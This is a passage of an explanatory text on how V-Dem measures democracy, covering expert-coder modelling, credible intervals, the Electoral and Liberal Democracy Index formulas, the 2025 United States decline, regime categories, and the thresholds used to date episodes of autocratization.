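Because the true scores of real countries are unknown, researchers can invent scores, simulate coders who rate them with various errors, and see which method comes closest to the invented scores. *IRT Models for Expert-Coded Panel Data* (Marquardt and Pemstein, 2018) did this and found that models of V-Dem's type outperform averages when coders differ in reliability and strictness. *Estimating Latent Traits from Expert Surveys*, a later study by the same researchers, found that the two methods perform about equally well when such differences are small. Both researchers helped build V-Dem's model, but the results make sense, because correcting for strictness changes little when coders are about equally strict.

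With plain averages, the 95 percent margins of error around the Dutch scores for political killings overlap substantially across all periods since 1900, so they do not clearly separate the Nazi occupation from the peaceful decades before and after it. With the model, the occupation is clearly worse. A method that could not detect a difference this large would have little chance of detecting the smaller changes of gradual autocratization.

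### Reading a credible interval

The software generates 1,800 plausible values for each country and year, with more of them where the data and the priors make the true value more likely. V-Dem reports the middle value as its estimate, along with the narrowest range that contains 68 percent of the values, or about 1,224 of them. This range is a 68 percent *credible interval*, which means the true value has a 68 percent probability of lying within it, given the model.

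The interval widens when there are few coders or when they disagree in ways that their strictness and reliability do not explain. For political killings, the estimates for Germany and the United States generally fall within two neighbouring categories, while Cambodia's often span three because it has fewer coders and they disagree more. But Cambodia's interval narrows for the years of the genocide, which every coder put in the lowest category. V-Dem usually has only one coder per country for years before 1900, so those estimates are much less certain.

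V-Dem carries this uncertainty through to its indices. For 2025, it scored the United States at 0.57 on the Liberal Democracy Index, with a 68 percent interval from 0.51 to 0.62, so there is an almost one in three chance that the true value lies outside that range. A 95 percent interval would be roughly twice as wide, from about 0.45 to 0.67. V-Dem ranked the country 51st of 179, but the true order of countries with scores a few hundredths apart could easily be different.

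The fall from the previous year is much clearer than the rank. As a rule of thumb, Coppedge and colleagues treat a difference as real, not measurement error, when the two intervals do not overlap. The 2024 estimate was 0.75. Its interval would have to extend 0.13 below that, to 0.62, to overlap with the 2025 interval. That is more than twice as far as the 2025 interval extends below its own estimate.

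The evidence for the decline in the Electoral Democracy Index, from 0.84 to 0.74, is weaker. The 2025 interval runs from 0.69 to 0.79. If the 2024 estimate had the same margin of 0.05, its interval would have started at 0.79, where the 2025 interval ends. If the errors in the two years were also independent, the probability that the index really fell would still be about 92 percent.

Pemstein and colleagues recommend calculating such probabilities directly from the plausible values, as the share in which the later year is lower. This works better for gradual change, which the overlap rule is slow to detect. If a country lost 0.02 a year and each estimate had a margin of 0.05 on either side, the ranges would take about five years to stop overlapping, long enough for a government to replace most of the people meant to check it.

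### Changing standards and shared errors

A credible interval covers only the kinds of error the model allows for. The model gives each coder one set of cut-points per question and applies it to every year. If coders become stricter over time, their lower ratings will appear in the estimates as a decline in the country.

Suppose all five of a country's coders have the lenient coder's cut-points, the true value is 0.5, and all five answer 3, the most likely answer. The model's best fit is then 0.7. The next year nothing changes in the country, but all five coders become as strict as the strict coder and answer 2. Under the old cut-points, a 2 means a value between −0.8 and 0.2, so the best fit drops to −0.3. The model would register a false decline of a whole category, and because the coders still agree, the error would not show in the interval.

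If only one coder had become stricter, the other four would have kept the estimate roughly in place, and the model would have begun to treat the fifth as less reliable. V-Dem also checks for such shifts separately, by comparing each coder's newest ratings with what the model would predict from that coder's past behaviour and from colleagues' answers. Neither safeguard works when all the coders shift together. In *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024), a defence of V-Dem's methods, project members Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues concede that the model would probably be unable to adjust if all of a country's experts became stricter in unison.

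V-Dem corrects for some differences between generations of coders. Experts who joined between the first wave and 2020 mostly rated only the years since 2005, and may judge a country against its recent past rather than its whole history. V-Dem compares their ratings with those of the original coders for the years both groups scored. If the newcomers average 3.0 and the original coders 2.6, it subtracts 0.4 from the newcomers' ratings when calculating the model's starting point for that country. Since 2020, it has also asked new coders to rate 1900, 1925, 1950, 1975 and 2000, so that they consider the country's full history. These steps make the groups more comparable, but they would not detect a change in standards that affected both groups at once.

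Coders who rely on the same misleading sources also share an error, even if their cut-points never move. Each rating then combines the true value, the shared error, and the coder's own error. Averaging over more coders reduces only the effect of their own errors.

For example, suppose the coders' personal errors have a standard deviation of 20 percent of the scale, and they all share an error of 5 percent. With five coders, the standard error of their average is 9 percent, and the shared error hardly matters. With a hundred coders, the standard error falls to 2 percent, but the average is still 5 percent off. The 95 percent interval is so narrow that it will usually miss the true value.

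A shared error that stays constant would distort a country's level but not its trend, because it cancels out when V-Dem compares two years. If the error changes, the measured change equals the real change plus the change in the error. A real fall of 0.1 with a constant error would produce the same ratings as no real change with raters who had become more pessimistic by 0.1. No statistical model can distinguish these two cases using only the ratings.

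Vignettes could help with part of this. The facts of an invented case stay the same, so if the same coders scored the same vignette lower in 2025 than in 2018, their standards must have risen. V-Dem's model cannot currently use such a pattern because it assumes that each coder's cut-points are fixed. Vignettes would also miss errors that come from shared misinformation, since they supply all the facts. In *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment on V-Dem's coders to examine whether they have grown more pessimistic.

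## Combining estimates into a score and a regime category

The measurement model gives V-Dem an estimate and a margin of error for each question in each country and year. There are hundreds of questions, so few readers can use these estimates directly. Readers want one score for Hungary, or to know whether India is still a democracy. V-Dem therefore combines the estimates in stages, and at each stage its researchers must decide how much each part should count.

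### From indicators to components

V-Dem first combines indicators on the same subject into a component. The freedom of expression component, for example, has nine indicators, which cover government censorship, harassment of journalists, media bias, self-censorship, press criticism of the government, the range of views in the press, freedom of discussion for men, freedom of discussion for women, and academic and cultural freedom.

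V-Dem combines the indicators using factor analysis, which estimates one hidden quantity behind several measurements that tend to rise and fall together. Indicators that follow the others closely get more weight. The drawback is that a selective attack may barely lower the component's score. If a government attacks universities but leaves newspapers alone, one indicator falls while the other eight stay the same.

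V-Dem tracks uncertainty as it combines estimates into an index (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026, *V-Dem Methodology v16*). It runs each factor analysis 600 times, each with a different set of plausible values from the measurement model. It then applies the index formula to 900 sets of plausible component scores and publishes the median result.

### Half sum, half product

The Electoral Democracy Index (EDI) has five components: elected officials, suffrage, clean elections, freedom of association and freedom of expression. Averaging them would be simplest, and would let strength in one make up for weakness in another. Multiplying them would be much stricter, because a single component near zero would pull the score close to zero.

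Coppedge and colleagues see merit in both. Universal suffrage is worth little if the opposition can't stand or the government falsifies the count, which is an argument for multiplying. But before 1971, when Swiss women could not yet vote in national elections, they could still organise, protest and read an independent press. Italians under Mussolini could not. An index should register that difference, which is an argument for averaging. V-Dem's researchers found no strong reason to prefer either method, so they gave each half the weight. The V-Dem codebook states the formula as follows, with shorter names here:

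EDI = ½ × (E × S × C × A × X) + ½ × (E/8 + S/8 + C/4 + A/4 + X/4)

- **E** is elected officials and **S** is suffrage.
- **C** is clean elections.
- **A** is freedom of association and **X** is freedom of expression.

In the sum, elected officials and suffrage each get half the weight of any other component because a country can score highly on them just by meeting formal requirements.

To see the product's effect, suppose a country scores 0.9 on all five components. The weighted sum is 0.9, the product is 0.9⁵ = 0.590, and the EDI is halfway between them, at 0.745. Then the government cracks down on the press, and freedom of expression falls to 0.5. The sum drops to 0.8, the product drops to 0.328, and the EDI drops by 0.181 to 0.564. A plain average would have dropped by 0.08, from 0.9 to 0.82.

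In a weaker democracy the product has the opposite effect. If all five components are at 0.5 and one falls by the same 0.4, to 0.1, the EDI falls by only 0.063, less than a plain average would. The EDI therefore reacts most strongly to early damage in a healthy democracy. This is useful for detecting backsliding, but it also means that a 0.1 fall in the EDI can reflect a small change in the components in one country and a large one in another.

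Multiplying the components partly addresses Scheppele's objection to scoring each rule separately, because the effect of one weak component then depends on how strong the others are. But the formula applies the same interaction to every country, so it cannot represent a specific combination of rules like Hungary's budget trap.

Coppedge and colleagues compared their formula with a pure sum, a pure product and several other weightings. The resulting scores correlate at between 0.94 and 0.99 and differ mainly in their average level. These correlations are good evidence that the choice of formula hardly affects broad comparisons, but weaker evidence about a single country's decline, because most of the correlation comes from large differences between countries like Norway and North Korea, which would appear under any formula.

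### Adding checks on the executive

The Liberal Democracy Index (LDI) combines the EDI with a liberal component, L. This is the plain average of three scores: legislative constraints on the executive, judicial constraints on the executive, and equality before the law and individual liberties. The formula again gives equal weight to a sum and a product:

LDI = ¼ × P + ¼ × L + ½ × P × L, where P = EDI^1.585

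V-Dem's researchers chose the exponent 1.585 so that a hypothetical country with an EDI of 0.5 and perfect checks on the executive would also score 0.5 on the LDI. With L = 1, the formula becomes ¾P + ¼ = ½, so P has to be one third. Raising 0.5 to the power of 1.585 gives one third.

As a result, checks on the executive affect the score more where elections are already democratic. If L falls by 0.1, the LDI loses about 0.07 in a country with an EDI of 0.9, but only about 0.04 in a country with an EDI of 0.5. Coppedge and colleagues say they arrived at this formula "tentatively", after long discussion. It reflects a judgment about what liberal democracy means, which data can't prove right.

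### The United States in 2025

The formulas help explain the American declines of 2025, from 0.75 to 0.57 on the LDI and from 0.84 to 0.74 on the EDI. Nord and colleagues give scores for most of the components:

| Component | Earlier score | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Legislative constraints | 0.86 (2024) | 0.61 |
| Judicial constraints | 0.90 (2024) | 0.84 |
| Equality before the law and individual liberties | 0.94 (2023) | 0.82 |
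| Freedom of expression | 0.94 (2023) | 0.73 |
| Freedom of association | 0.94 (2024) | 0.91 |
| Clean elections | 2024 level | almost unchanged |
| Suffrage and elected officials | 2024 level | unchanged |

The 2025 figures give a liberal component of (0.61 + 0.84 + 0.82) / 3 = 0.757. With an EDI of 0.74, P is 0.62, so the LDI should be 0.155 + 0.189 + 0.235 = 0.579. V-Dem's published 0.57 differs slightly because of rounding and because V-Dem takes the middle of 900 results.

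Legislative constraints fell furthest, but they account for less of the LDI's decline than the size of their drop in the table suggests. Working backward from the 2024 scores gives a liberal component of about 0.89 in that year. The LDI would have dropped to about 0.67 if only the liberal component had fallen, and to about 0.65 if only the EDI had fallen. The decline in electoral democracy, which came almost entirely from freedom of expression, therefore lowered the LDI at least as much as the weakening of Congress, the courts and equal treatment under the law did.

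The clean elections index stayed near its 2024 level because V-Dem carried most of the index's scores forward from the 2024 vote. If suffrage and elected officials both score 1, the formula implies that the index stood at about 0.90. The November 2026 midterms give the experts a new election to score. If their scores lowered the index to 0.70 and nothing else changed, the EDI would drop to 0.65 and the LDI to about 0.51.

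The individual indicators also need careful reading. On scales from 0 to 4, "executive oversight" fell from 3.2 in 2023 to 1.4 in 2025, and "legislature investigates in practice" fell from 3.7 to 2.3. Nord and colleagues read the two together as showing that Congress is now unlikely to question or investigate the executive. But only the second indicator is about Congress, and a 2 on it means even odds, so a score of 2.3 means an investigation is slightly more likely than not, which is still a steep fall from near certainty.

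According to the V-Dem Steering Committee, only 36 of the 25,464 country-years since 1789 saw a larger one-year fall in the LDI than this one. The largest, 0.49, was in the Netherlands in 1940, the year of the German invasion. Nord and colleagues count six larger falls since 2000. Five followed military coups, and the sixth followed the Tunisian president's seizure of power. Many of the 25,464 country-years could not have seen a fall this large, however, because a country that starts at 0.15 cannot lose 0.18.

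Both American scores come from the same release of the data. V-Dem warns against comparing index values across releases because the group of coders and their ratings of past years change each time. Anyone who took the 2024 score from last year's report and the 2025 score from this year's could mistake these revisions for political change.

### Why other indices fell less

Two other widely used ratings also fell in 2025, but by much less. The Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU), the research arm of the group that publishes *The Economist*, rates countries from 0 to 10. These figures come from Pew Research Center's *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America’s democracy*:

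| Index | Scale | 2015 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Fall in 2025, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem LDI | 0 to 1 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 18% |
| Freedom House | 0 to 100 | 90 | 83 | 84 | 81 | 3% |
| EIU | 0 to 10 | 8.05 | 7.85 | 7.85 | 7.65 | 2% |

Much of the gap comes from how the two indices combine their components. Freedom House adds up its points. A plain average of the eight V-Dem components would have fallen by about 0.08, even with two of the starting values taken from 2023, but V-Dem's formulas produced a fall of 0.18 because several components of a high-scoring democracy dropped at once.

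The indices also cover different things. A three-point fall at Freedom House could mean that scores on three of its 25 questions each dropped by one point. None of the 25 is specifically about legislative investigations, where V-Dem recorded one of its largest declines. Freedom House also starts from the previous year's score, which makes large changes less likely.

The EIU rates political participation and political culture alongside elections, government and civil liberties. Scores for participation and culture need not fall when Congress stops questioning the president. Mass protest might even count as participation, and about seven million Americans joined the "No Kings" rallies in October 2025.

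Some of the difference may also come from V-Dem's experts judging 2025 too harshly or the other raters judging it too mildly, but this can't be determined from the formulas.

All three ratings put American democracy in 2025 at its lowest level since at least 2005, so the long-term decline is fairly well established. The ratings are less reliable for small annual changes. From 2020 to 2023, the LDI recovered from 0.73 to 0.79, while Freedom House's score did not change and the EIU's fell slightly. In 2024, the LDI fell by 0.04 while Freedom House's score rose by a point.

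### What counts as the world average

A similar choice arises when researchers combine countries into a figure for the whole world. They can count every country equally, or give more weight to those with more people, land or economic output. Nord and colleagues calculate all four versions of the average LDI:

| Weight | Peak | Fall from peak to 2025 | Level in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every country equal | 0.41 in 2012 | 10% | back to 1995 |
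| Population | 0.39 in 2003 | 30% | back to 1978 |
| Territory | not given | not given | back to 1989 |
| Economic output | 0.60 in 2000 | over 36% | lowest in over 50 years |

The report leads with the population-weighted figure, which shows that democracy for the average person has returned to its 1978 level. It argues that democracy means rule by the people, so the number of people who have it matters, and gains in a small country like the Seychelles do not make up for losses in India or the United States.

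The choice of weights greatly changes how much one country affects the world average. When all 179 countries are weighted equally, the American fall of 0.18 lowers the average by 0.001. When they are weighted by population, the United States has about 4 percent of the total weight, and the same fall lowers the average by about 0.008. India has four times as many people, and so four times the weight.

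The pattern also appears in the EDI. In the updated version of Our World in Data's *The world has recently become less democratic* (2022), the average EDI fell from 0.53 in 2012 to 0.48 in 2025 when countries are weighted equally, and from 0.49 to 0.38 when they are weighted by population.

A population-weighted average describes the conditions people live under, while an unweighted average is better for studying how political systems tend to fare, because it counts each country as one case. The weighted average can also fall without any political change. This happens when an autocracy's population grows faster than that of the democracies, so that a larger share of the world's people live under autocracy.

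Four of V-Dem's five principal investigators object to the headline in a commentary printed in the same report. They prefer to weight countries equally and to look at them one by one. The unweighted LDI average fell from 0.374 in 2024 to 0.372 in 2025, and the United States accounted for roughly half of that drop. The LDI changed by a statistically significant amount in only four of the 179 countries. The Steering Committee likewise stresses that most countries are about as democratic as they were in 2015.

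Testing for change over one year is useful, but it can miss a gradual decline in which no single year's change is large enough to register. Ten-year comparisons are more informative. Between 2015 and 2025, freedom of expression declined substantially in 44 countries and improved substantially in 11, counting only changes of at least 0.05 with uncertainty intervals that did not overlap. Most countries showed no substantial change.

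### Where the categories begin and end

For many purposes people want a label instead of a score. Nord and colleagues use Regimes of the World, a scheme that Anna Lührmann and colleagues built on V-Dem's data in 2018. It has four categories:

- A **closed autocracy** does not choose its chief executive through multiparty elections.
- An **electoral autocracy** holds multiparty elections, but they are not free and fair enough, or people lack the freedoms that would make them meaningful.
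- An **electoral democracy** has free and fair multiparty elections and an EDI above 0.5.
- A **liberal democracy** also has a liberal component above 0.8 and meets separate conditions on access to justice and predictable law enforcement.

At the end of 2025, the scheme classified 35 countries as closed autocracies, 57 as electoral autocracies, 56 as electoral democracies and 31 as liberal democracies. The United States had just moved from liberal to electoral democracy, because its liberal component had dropped from about 0.89 to 0.76.

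A country must meet every condition for a category, so a country with a higher score can be placed in a lower category. In 2025, Canada scored 0.74 on the Liberal Democracy Index (LDI) and Italy scored 0.64, but the scheme classes Italy as a liberal democracy and Canada as an electoral democracy.

Countries with scores near a cut-off are also hard to classify. If a country's EDI is 0.51 with an interval from 0.46 to 0.56, its label could easily be wrong. V-Dem places such countries in a grey zone. In 2025, the zone included 13 countries classified as electoral democracies that might have been autocracies, and 8 classified as electoral autocracies that might have been democracies. The best count is 87 democracies and 92 autocracies, but the number of democracies could be anywhere from 74 to 95, so it is not certain that autocracies outnumber democracies.

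This uncertainty has a larger effect on population figures. Indonesia and Mexico, both in the grey zone on the autocratic side, together have about 400 million people, or 5 percent of the world's population. V-Dem also marks the United States as a country that might still be a liberal democracy. Nord and colleagues report that only 7 percent of people live in liberal democracies, the lowest share in over fifty years. If the United States still qualified, the share would be about 11 percent.

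The principal investigators call the breakpoints "arbitrary", since the underlying scores are continuous and nothing special happens at 0.5. The Steering Committee endorses the main indices but has not endorsed the scheme. The criticism is fair for the boundary between the two kinds of democracy, and for most of the boundary between democracy and autocracy. It is weaker for closed autocracies, because that category depends on whether a country holds multiparty elections for its leadership, a yes-or-no difference that would be hard to see in a score.

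Freedom House's statuses have the same problem. It sorts a country's totals for political rights and civil liberties into seven bands each, with 1 the best, and averages the two band numbers. Countries with an average of 2.5 or less are Free, those with 3 to 5 are Partly Free, and those with 5.5 or more are Not Free. A country with 30 points for political rights and 35 for civil liberties falls into bands 2 and 3, so it is Free with a total of 65 points. A country with 29 and 43 points falls into band 3 on both, so it is Partly Free despite its higher total of 72.

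Because the indices use different cut-offs, one country can carry several labels at once. The United States is an electoral democracy in Regimes of the World and Free according to Freedom House. The EIU has classed it as a "flawed democracy" since 2016, when its score fell below the cut-off of 8 for a "full democracy". The Polity Project, which produces an older American rating but has stopped publishing annual updates, wrote in January 2025 that the country was no longer a democracy.

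### India

The label matters most for India, which Regimes of the World classes as an electoral autocracy, a description the Indian government rejects. India's category changed after its scores fell for the independence of the election authority, the freedom and fairness of elections, and above all freedom of expression, the media and civil society.

The Lexical Index of Electoral Democracy, which classifies countries by whether they meet a series of mostly electoral conditions, still counts India as a democracy. According to Our World in Data, it and the other main ratings, including those from Freedom House and the EIU, all record a decline in India. The ratings differ on whether India is still a democracy.

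V-Dem does not place India in the grey zone, so on its own estimates measurement error alone is unlikely to explain the label. The disagreement is mainly about what a democracy requires. India has a strong claim to be one if voters need only be able to choose between competing parties and governments accept defeat, but a weaker claim if the press and civil society must also be free enough to inform voters and organise opposition. Dahl's list of guarantees supports the more demanding view but includes no threshold for press freedom.

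World totals depend heavily on how India is classified. By the Regimes of the World count, the number of people living in democracies fell from 3.9 billion in 2016 to 2.2 billion in 2025, and India's 1.4 billion people make up most of that fall. If India still counted as a democracy, about 44 percent of the world's population would live in one, instead of 26 percent. A report that gives the 26 percent figure should also give the 44 percent figure.

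### Hungary after Orbán's defeat

V-Dem also classed Hungary as an electoral autocracy at the end of 2025, again outside the grey zone. In April 2026, Orbán lost the parliamentary election to Péter Magyar's Tisza party. The result seems to count against the classification, because people do not usually expect an autocrat to lose an election and leave office.

It does refute any claim that Hungarians could no longer vote their government out, but the label "electoral autocracy" never implied that. An electoral autocracy holds real multiparty elections on terms that fall short of democratic standards, and the governing party sometimes loses them. Voters in the Gambia removed an autocratic president in 2016. In Montenegro, an election in 2020 ended nearly thirty years of rule by one party. In Zambia, an electoral autocracy since 2013, the opposition leader Hakainde Hichilema won the presidency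 in 2021. V-Dem classed all three countries as autocracies before these elections and as democracies afterwards, although it has since classed Zambia as an autocracy again.

If the label depended on who won, the same rules and media would count as democratic or autocratic depending on the result. A popular enough opposition can win an unfair election. But incumbents should lose less often where elections are less fair, so the result is some evidence that the contest was more open than V-Dem's experts had thought.

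The evidence is stronger on the electoral law, which the Center for Fundamental Rights had defended as favouring whichever party was more popular. The extra list votes go to any party that wins constituencies, so the rule stopped helping Fidesz once it fell behind. The result is much weaker evidence about the effects of the state's advertising money or the pro-government television stations.

Hungary's 2025 label uses election indicators from the 2022 parliamentary election. V-Dem's experts will score the 2026 vote for the next edition, and Hungary may then change category. Its other scores could take longer to recover. In Poland, a coalition replaced the governing party after the 2023 election and began to reverse that party's changes, but the country was still less democratic in 2025 than in 2015. Hungary's new government also inherits officials whom Fidesz appointed to long terms.

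### Publishing no overall score

International IDEA's *The Global State of Democracy Indices Methodology* (2026) argues that no single number should sum up a democracy, because countries can organise democracy in many legitimate ways and can do well in one respect and badly in another, differences that a "mash-up" index would hide. The intergovernmental organisation covers 174 countries with 155 indicators. It reports separate scores for representation, rights, the rule of law and participation, and breaks these down into 17 narrower measures.

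Under V-Dem's formula, an overall score can hide large differences between countries. A country that lets only men vote, and so has a suffrage score of 0.5, gets an EDI of 0.72 if it is perfect in every other respect. A country with small defects everywhere, scoring about 0.89 on all five components, gets the same EDI.

The principal investigators found a similar problem in the world average. When they split the EDI into its components, they saw two separate declines. One was a loss of freedom of expression and association in countries that still hold elections, which fits Bermeo's description of executive aggrandizement. The other, more recent decline was in the score for elected officials, mainly because of unelected takeovers in countries such as Mali, Niger, Myanmar and Afghanistan. The average quality of elections barely changed in the countries that still held them. The combined index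 shows a single decline, although the two have different causes and probably different remedies.

Refusing to publish an overall score also has drawbacks. International IDEA still has to combine its 155 indicators into four scores, so it makes many of the same choices about weights at a lower level. Readers who want an overall judgment will form their own, usually without stating their weights or estimating the margin of error. Governments can point to whichever of the four scores has improved. Separate scores also cannot show that voting rights lose much of their value when the press is not free, which V-Dem's multiplication of components is meant to capture.

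V-Dem avoids most of these problems by publishing the components next to the total. The total is most needed for dating the start of a decline. Four scores may start to fall in four different years, so a researcher who wants one date has to choose a single series and a threshold. V-Dem's researchers use the Electoral Democracy Index (EDI) as that series.

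## Dating the start and end of a decline

Every country's EDI score moves a little from year to year, so dating the start of a decline means deciding which small fall was the first that counted. V-Dem's researchers use a fixed rule, described in *Episodes of regime transformation* (Maerz, Edgell and colleagues, 2024). The rule defines *episodes* as dated periods of sustained change large enough to pass a set threshold. Applied to the scores for 1900 to 2019, it yields 680 episodes, with 253 declines and 427 improvements.

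### Five numbers

The rule, ERT for short, has five numbers. For a decline they are:

| Change in the EDI | Effect |
|---|---|
| A fall of 0.01 in one year | opens a possible episode |
| A total fall of 0.10 | makes it an episode |
| Five years without another annual fall of 0.01 | ends it |
| A rise of 0.03 in one year | ends it |
| A total rise of 0.10 within five years | ends it |

The same rule applies to improvements, with rises and falls swapped. Edgell, Maerz and colleagues (2020) document the rule in *Episodes of Regime Transformation Dataset (v2.0) Codebook* and chose five years because that is a typical electoral cycle. The final year of a decline is the last one with a fall of at least 0.01, regardless of how the decline ends.

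The V-Dem Institute's *R/get_eps.R*, the program that applies the rule, measures the total decline as the gap between the highest and lowest scores in the period. A country that loses 0.11 and then slowly regains 0.02 therefore still has an episode.

V-Dem used the rule again for its 2026 report. Nord and colleagues repeat the thresholds of 0.01 and 0.10, so the two numbers that decide whether a decline counts have not changed. They also mention "a couple of smaller methodological adjustments", but neither they nor the download page for the 2026 version, V-Dem Institute's *Episodes of Regime Transformation (ERT)*, describe them. The three numbers that end an episode may therefore have changed, and the values above come from the earlier documentation.

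### A decline that takes eight years to count

Here is the rule at work on an invented country whose score had been steady at 0.800:

| Year | EDI | Fall that year | Total fall | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | | | |
| 1 | 0.788 | 0.012 | 0.012 | possible episode |
| 2 | 0.774 | 0.014 | 0.026 | |
| 3 | 0.762 | 0.012 | 0.038 | |
| 4 | 0.748 | 0.014 | 0.052 | near miss |
| 5 | 0.735 | 0.013 | 0.065 | |
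| 6 | 0.720 | 0.015 | 0.080 | watchlist |
| 7 | 0.706 | 0.014 | 0.094 | |
| 8 | 0.688 | 0.018 | 0.112 | episode |

The two intermediate labels come from V-Dem's annual report. A country is a "near miss" once it has lost 0.05, half the required total, and it joins the watchlist at 0.075. V-Dem treats anything under 0.05 as noise.

If a country qualifies as declining in year 8 and V-Dem back-dates the start to year 1, the year 7 list of declining countries would omit it, while the year 8 list would show it as having declined for eight years.

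With a margin of 0.05 on each estimate, a score has to fall by 0.10 before the intervals around the earlier and later scores stop overlapping, which is a good reason to wait for a fall of that size before recording a decline. A lower threshold would catch declines sooner, but more of them would be measurement error.

The start date is much less certain than the decline itself, because it depends on a change of 0.01, which is well within the margin of error. If V-Dem later revised the score for year 1 from 0.788 to 0.792, the first fall would shrink to 0.008, too small to open an episode, and the start would move to year 2. The country would still have an episode, since it would have lost 0.104 by year 8.

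Estimated start dates have changed in real data. Using scores up to 2019, Maerz and colleagues dated the start of India's current decline to 2002, while the 2026 report dates it to 2009. Both dates are before Narendra Modi became prime minister in 2014, but they would lead someone looking for the cause of the decline to examine different years.

The end of a decline can also take years to confirm. If the invented country's score stays near 0.69 after year 8, V-Dem has to wait until year 13 to declare the decline over, and will then date its end to year 8. If the score jumps by 0.04 in year 9, the decline is over at once. If the score recovers by 0.02 a year, no single rise is large enough to end the decline, so V-Dem will go on counting the country as autocratizing until year 13, even though its score has been improving for five years.

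Greece may be in such a waiting period. V-Dem lists it among the countries now in decline, although Nord and colleagues write that the worsening seems to have paused for two years. Mauritius left the list much faster. V-Dem's 2025 report still classed it as an autocratizer, but a 2024 election had brought in a new government, and the country's scores then rose so sharply that it now leads the list of recovering countries.

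### Declines that the rule misses

A second invented country also starts at 0.800 and loses 0.009 every year for 20 years. It ends at 0.620, having lost 0.18, nearly twice the required total. Under the published rule it never has an episode, because no single year's fall reaches 0.01.

A third country loses the same total over the same 20 years, but it loses 0.011 in the first year of every five and 0.0085 in each of the other four. This country does have an episode, which begins with the fall in year 1. The 0.011 falls in years 6 and 11 keep it going, and the total loss passes 0.10 in year 11.

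Real scores never change as evenly as the second country's. If annual changes averaged −0.009 with a standard deviation of 0.005, the score would fall by at least 0.01 in about 42 percent of years, and a possible episode would soon open. At an average of −0.005 with the same standard deviation, it would fall that much in only 16 percent of years. Most possible episodes would then end after five years without such a fall, before the total decline reached 0.10. A rule of this kind could therefore miss a large loss of democracy, or of human control, if the loss were slow enough.

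Brief recoveries can also hide a decline. Suppose a country's score falls from 0.80 to 0.71 over several years, rises to 0.75 after a well-run election, and then falls to 0.66. The rise splits the decline into two drops of 0.09, each below the 0.10 threshold, so no episode is recorded even though the score has fallen by 0.14 overall. Jumps of this size are most likely in election years, when the election scores are updated.

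### The countries that joined the list in 2026

V-Dem identified ten declining countries for the first time in its 2026 report, using scores up to 2025. The "episode start" it lists for each country is the last year before the decline, so scores first fell one year later. Hungary's listed year, for example, is 2009, and its score first fell in 2010, the year Orbán took office.

| Country | Listed year | First fall | Years from first fall to 2025 | Status in the previous report |
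|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croatia | 2012 | 2013 | 12 | near miss |
| Cambodia | 2015 | 2016 | 9 | none |
| Togo | 2016 | 2017 | 8 | watchlist |
| United Kingdom | 2020 | 2021 | 4 | none |
| Italy | 2021 | 2022 | 3 | near miss |
| Madagascar, Slovakia, Slovenia | 2022 | 2023 | 2 | watchlist |
| Kuwait, United States | 2023 | 2024 | 1 | none |

The median delay is two and a half years, but delays vary widely, and the slowest declines take longest to appear. The United States and Kuwait qualified quickly because they lost so much in 2025. Croatia took twelve years. If its total loss has only just passed 0.10, it lost about 0.008 a year on average, which is slower than the second invented country. Its decline counts as an episode only because the falls were uneven.

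The report's chart of all 44 declining countries is a better source for start dates than its table of the ten largest declines that followed a recent democratization. The start years in that table are identical, in the same order, to those in the table for a different group of ten countries, which must be a copying error. For example, the first table lists 2022 for Myanmar, although the coup took place in 2021. The chart correctly shows 2020 as the last year before the decline.

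The watchlist and the near misses gave some warning of six of the ten new cases. The lack of warning is unsurprising for Kuwait, where the emir suspended parliament in 2024, and for the United States, but harder to explain for Cambodia and the United Kingdom. Nord and colleagues describe Cambodia's decline as a decade of marginal losses that added up, yet a year earlier the country was not even a near miss. Its measured loss must have risen from under 0.05 to over 0.10 between two editions, unless an earlier possible episode had lapsed and the new data revived it. Either way, revised scores for past years probably contributed, so not all of the nine-year delay is due to the rule.

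The new watchlist has eight countries close to qualifying as autocratizers: Bulgaria, Cyprus, Namibia, Portugal, Russia, Sierra Leone, Sudan and Vanuatu. Cyprus, Namibia and Russia were already on it a year ago, so a country can stay on the list for some time without entering an episode. Vanuatu had the second-largest one-year fall in the world in 2025, after the United States, but its decline still has not reached 0.10.

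### Why past counts change

The 2025 report lists 45 autocratizing countries for 2024, and the 2026 report lists 44 for 2025. The totals look similar even though eleven countries left the list and ten joined between the two reports.

In the new data, however, at least 47 countries were declining in 2024, not 45. All 44 countries on the current list had their first fall by 2024, so they were already declining that year. Three of the countries that left the list, Gabon, Lebanon and Mongolia, had their last fall in 2024, so they count as well.

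The count for 2025 will probably rise too, because it leaves out countries whose slow declines began recently. V-Dem will add them in later editions if their scores keep falling. None of the 44 declines in the current count began in 2025, since a country could begin and qualify in the same year only by losing 0.10 in that year. By the current data, the number of autocratizing countries peaked at 50 in 2021, and the fall since then may be partly an effect of this delay. Nord and colleagues warn against concluding that the wave has passed its peak, and they note that the 2021 figure itself went up in this edition.

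Because each release revises past scores, a decline can also disappear from the record. Sierra Leone and Sudan were on last year's list, but their totals are now slightly below 0.10, so they no longer have an episode in any recent year.

Countries often leave the list without recovering. Of the eleven that left, only Gabon, Lebanon, Mauritius and South Korea had clearly recovered. Five stabilized at a lower level of democracy, though two of them, Bangladesh and Tanzania, declined again in 2025. Sierra Leone and Sudan dropped out because they no longer met the threshold. Russia and Türkiye had left earlier, after their governments had established stable autocracies with little democracy left to lose.

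### How much depends on the thresholds

Maerz and colleagues chose the default values by checking which ones gave dates that fitted the histories of individual countries. They wanted to capture meaningful changes as early as possible and to keep declines and improvements from overlapping. The method is reasonable but relies on their reading of those histories. They also published software that lets anyone change the values and see how the episodes change.

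The 2026 report contains a simple test of one threshold, because V-Dem finds its near misses by running the same rule with 0.05 in place of 0.10. Adding the near misses and the watchlist countries to the main list gives the following totals:

| Required total change | Countries declining | Countries improving |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 44 | 18 |
| 0.075 | 52 | 21 |
| 0.05 | 68 | 26 |

The number of countries counted as declining is very sensitive to the threshold, but at every threshold about two and a half countries are declining for each one that is improving. The claim that nearly a quarter of the world's countries are autocratizing therefore depends on the choice of 0.10, but the claim that autocratization is now the dominant trend does not.

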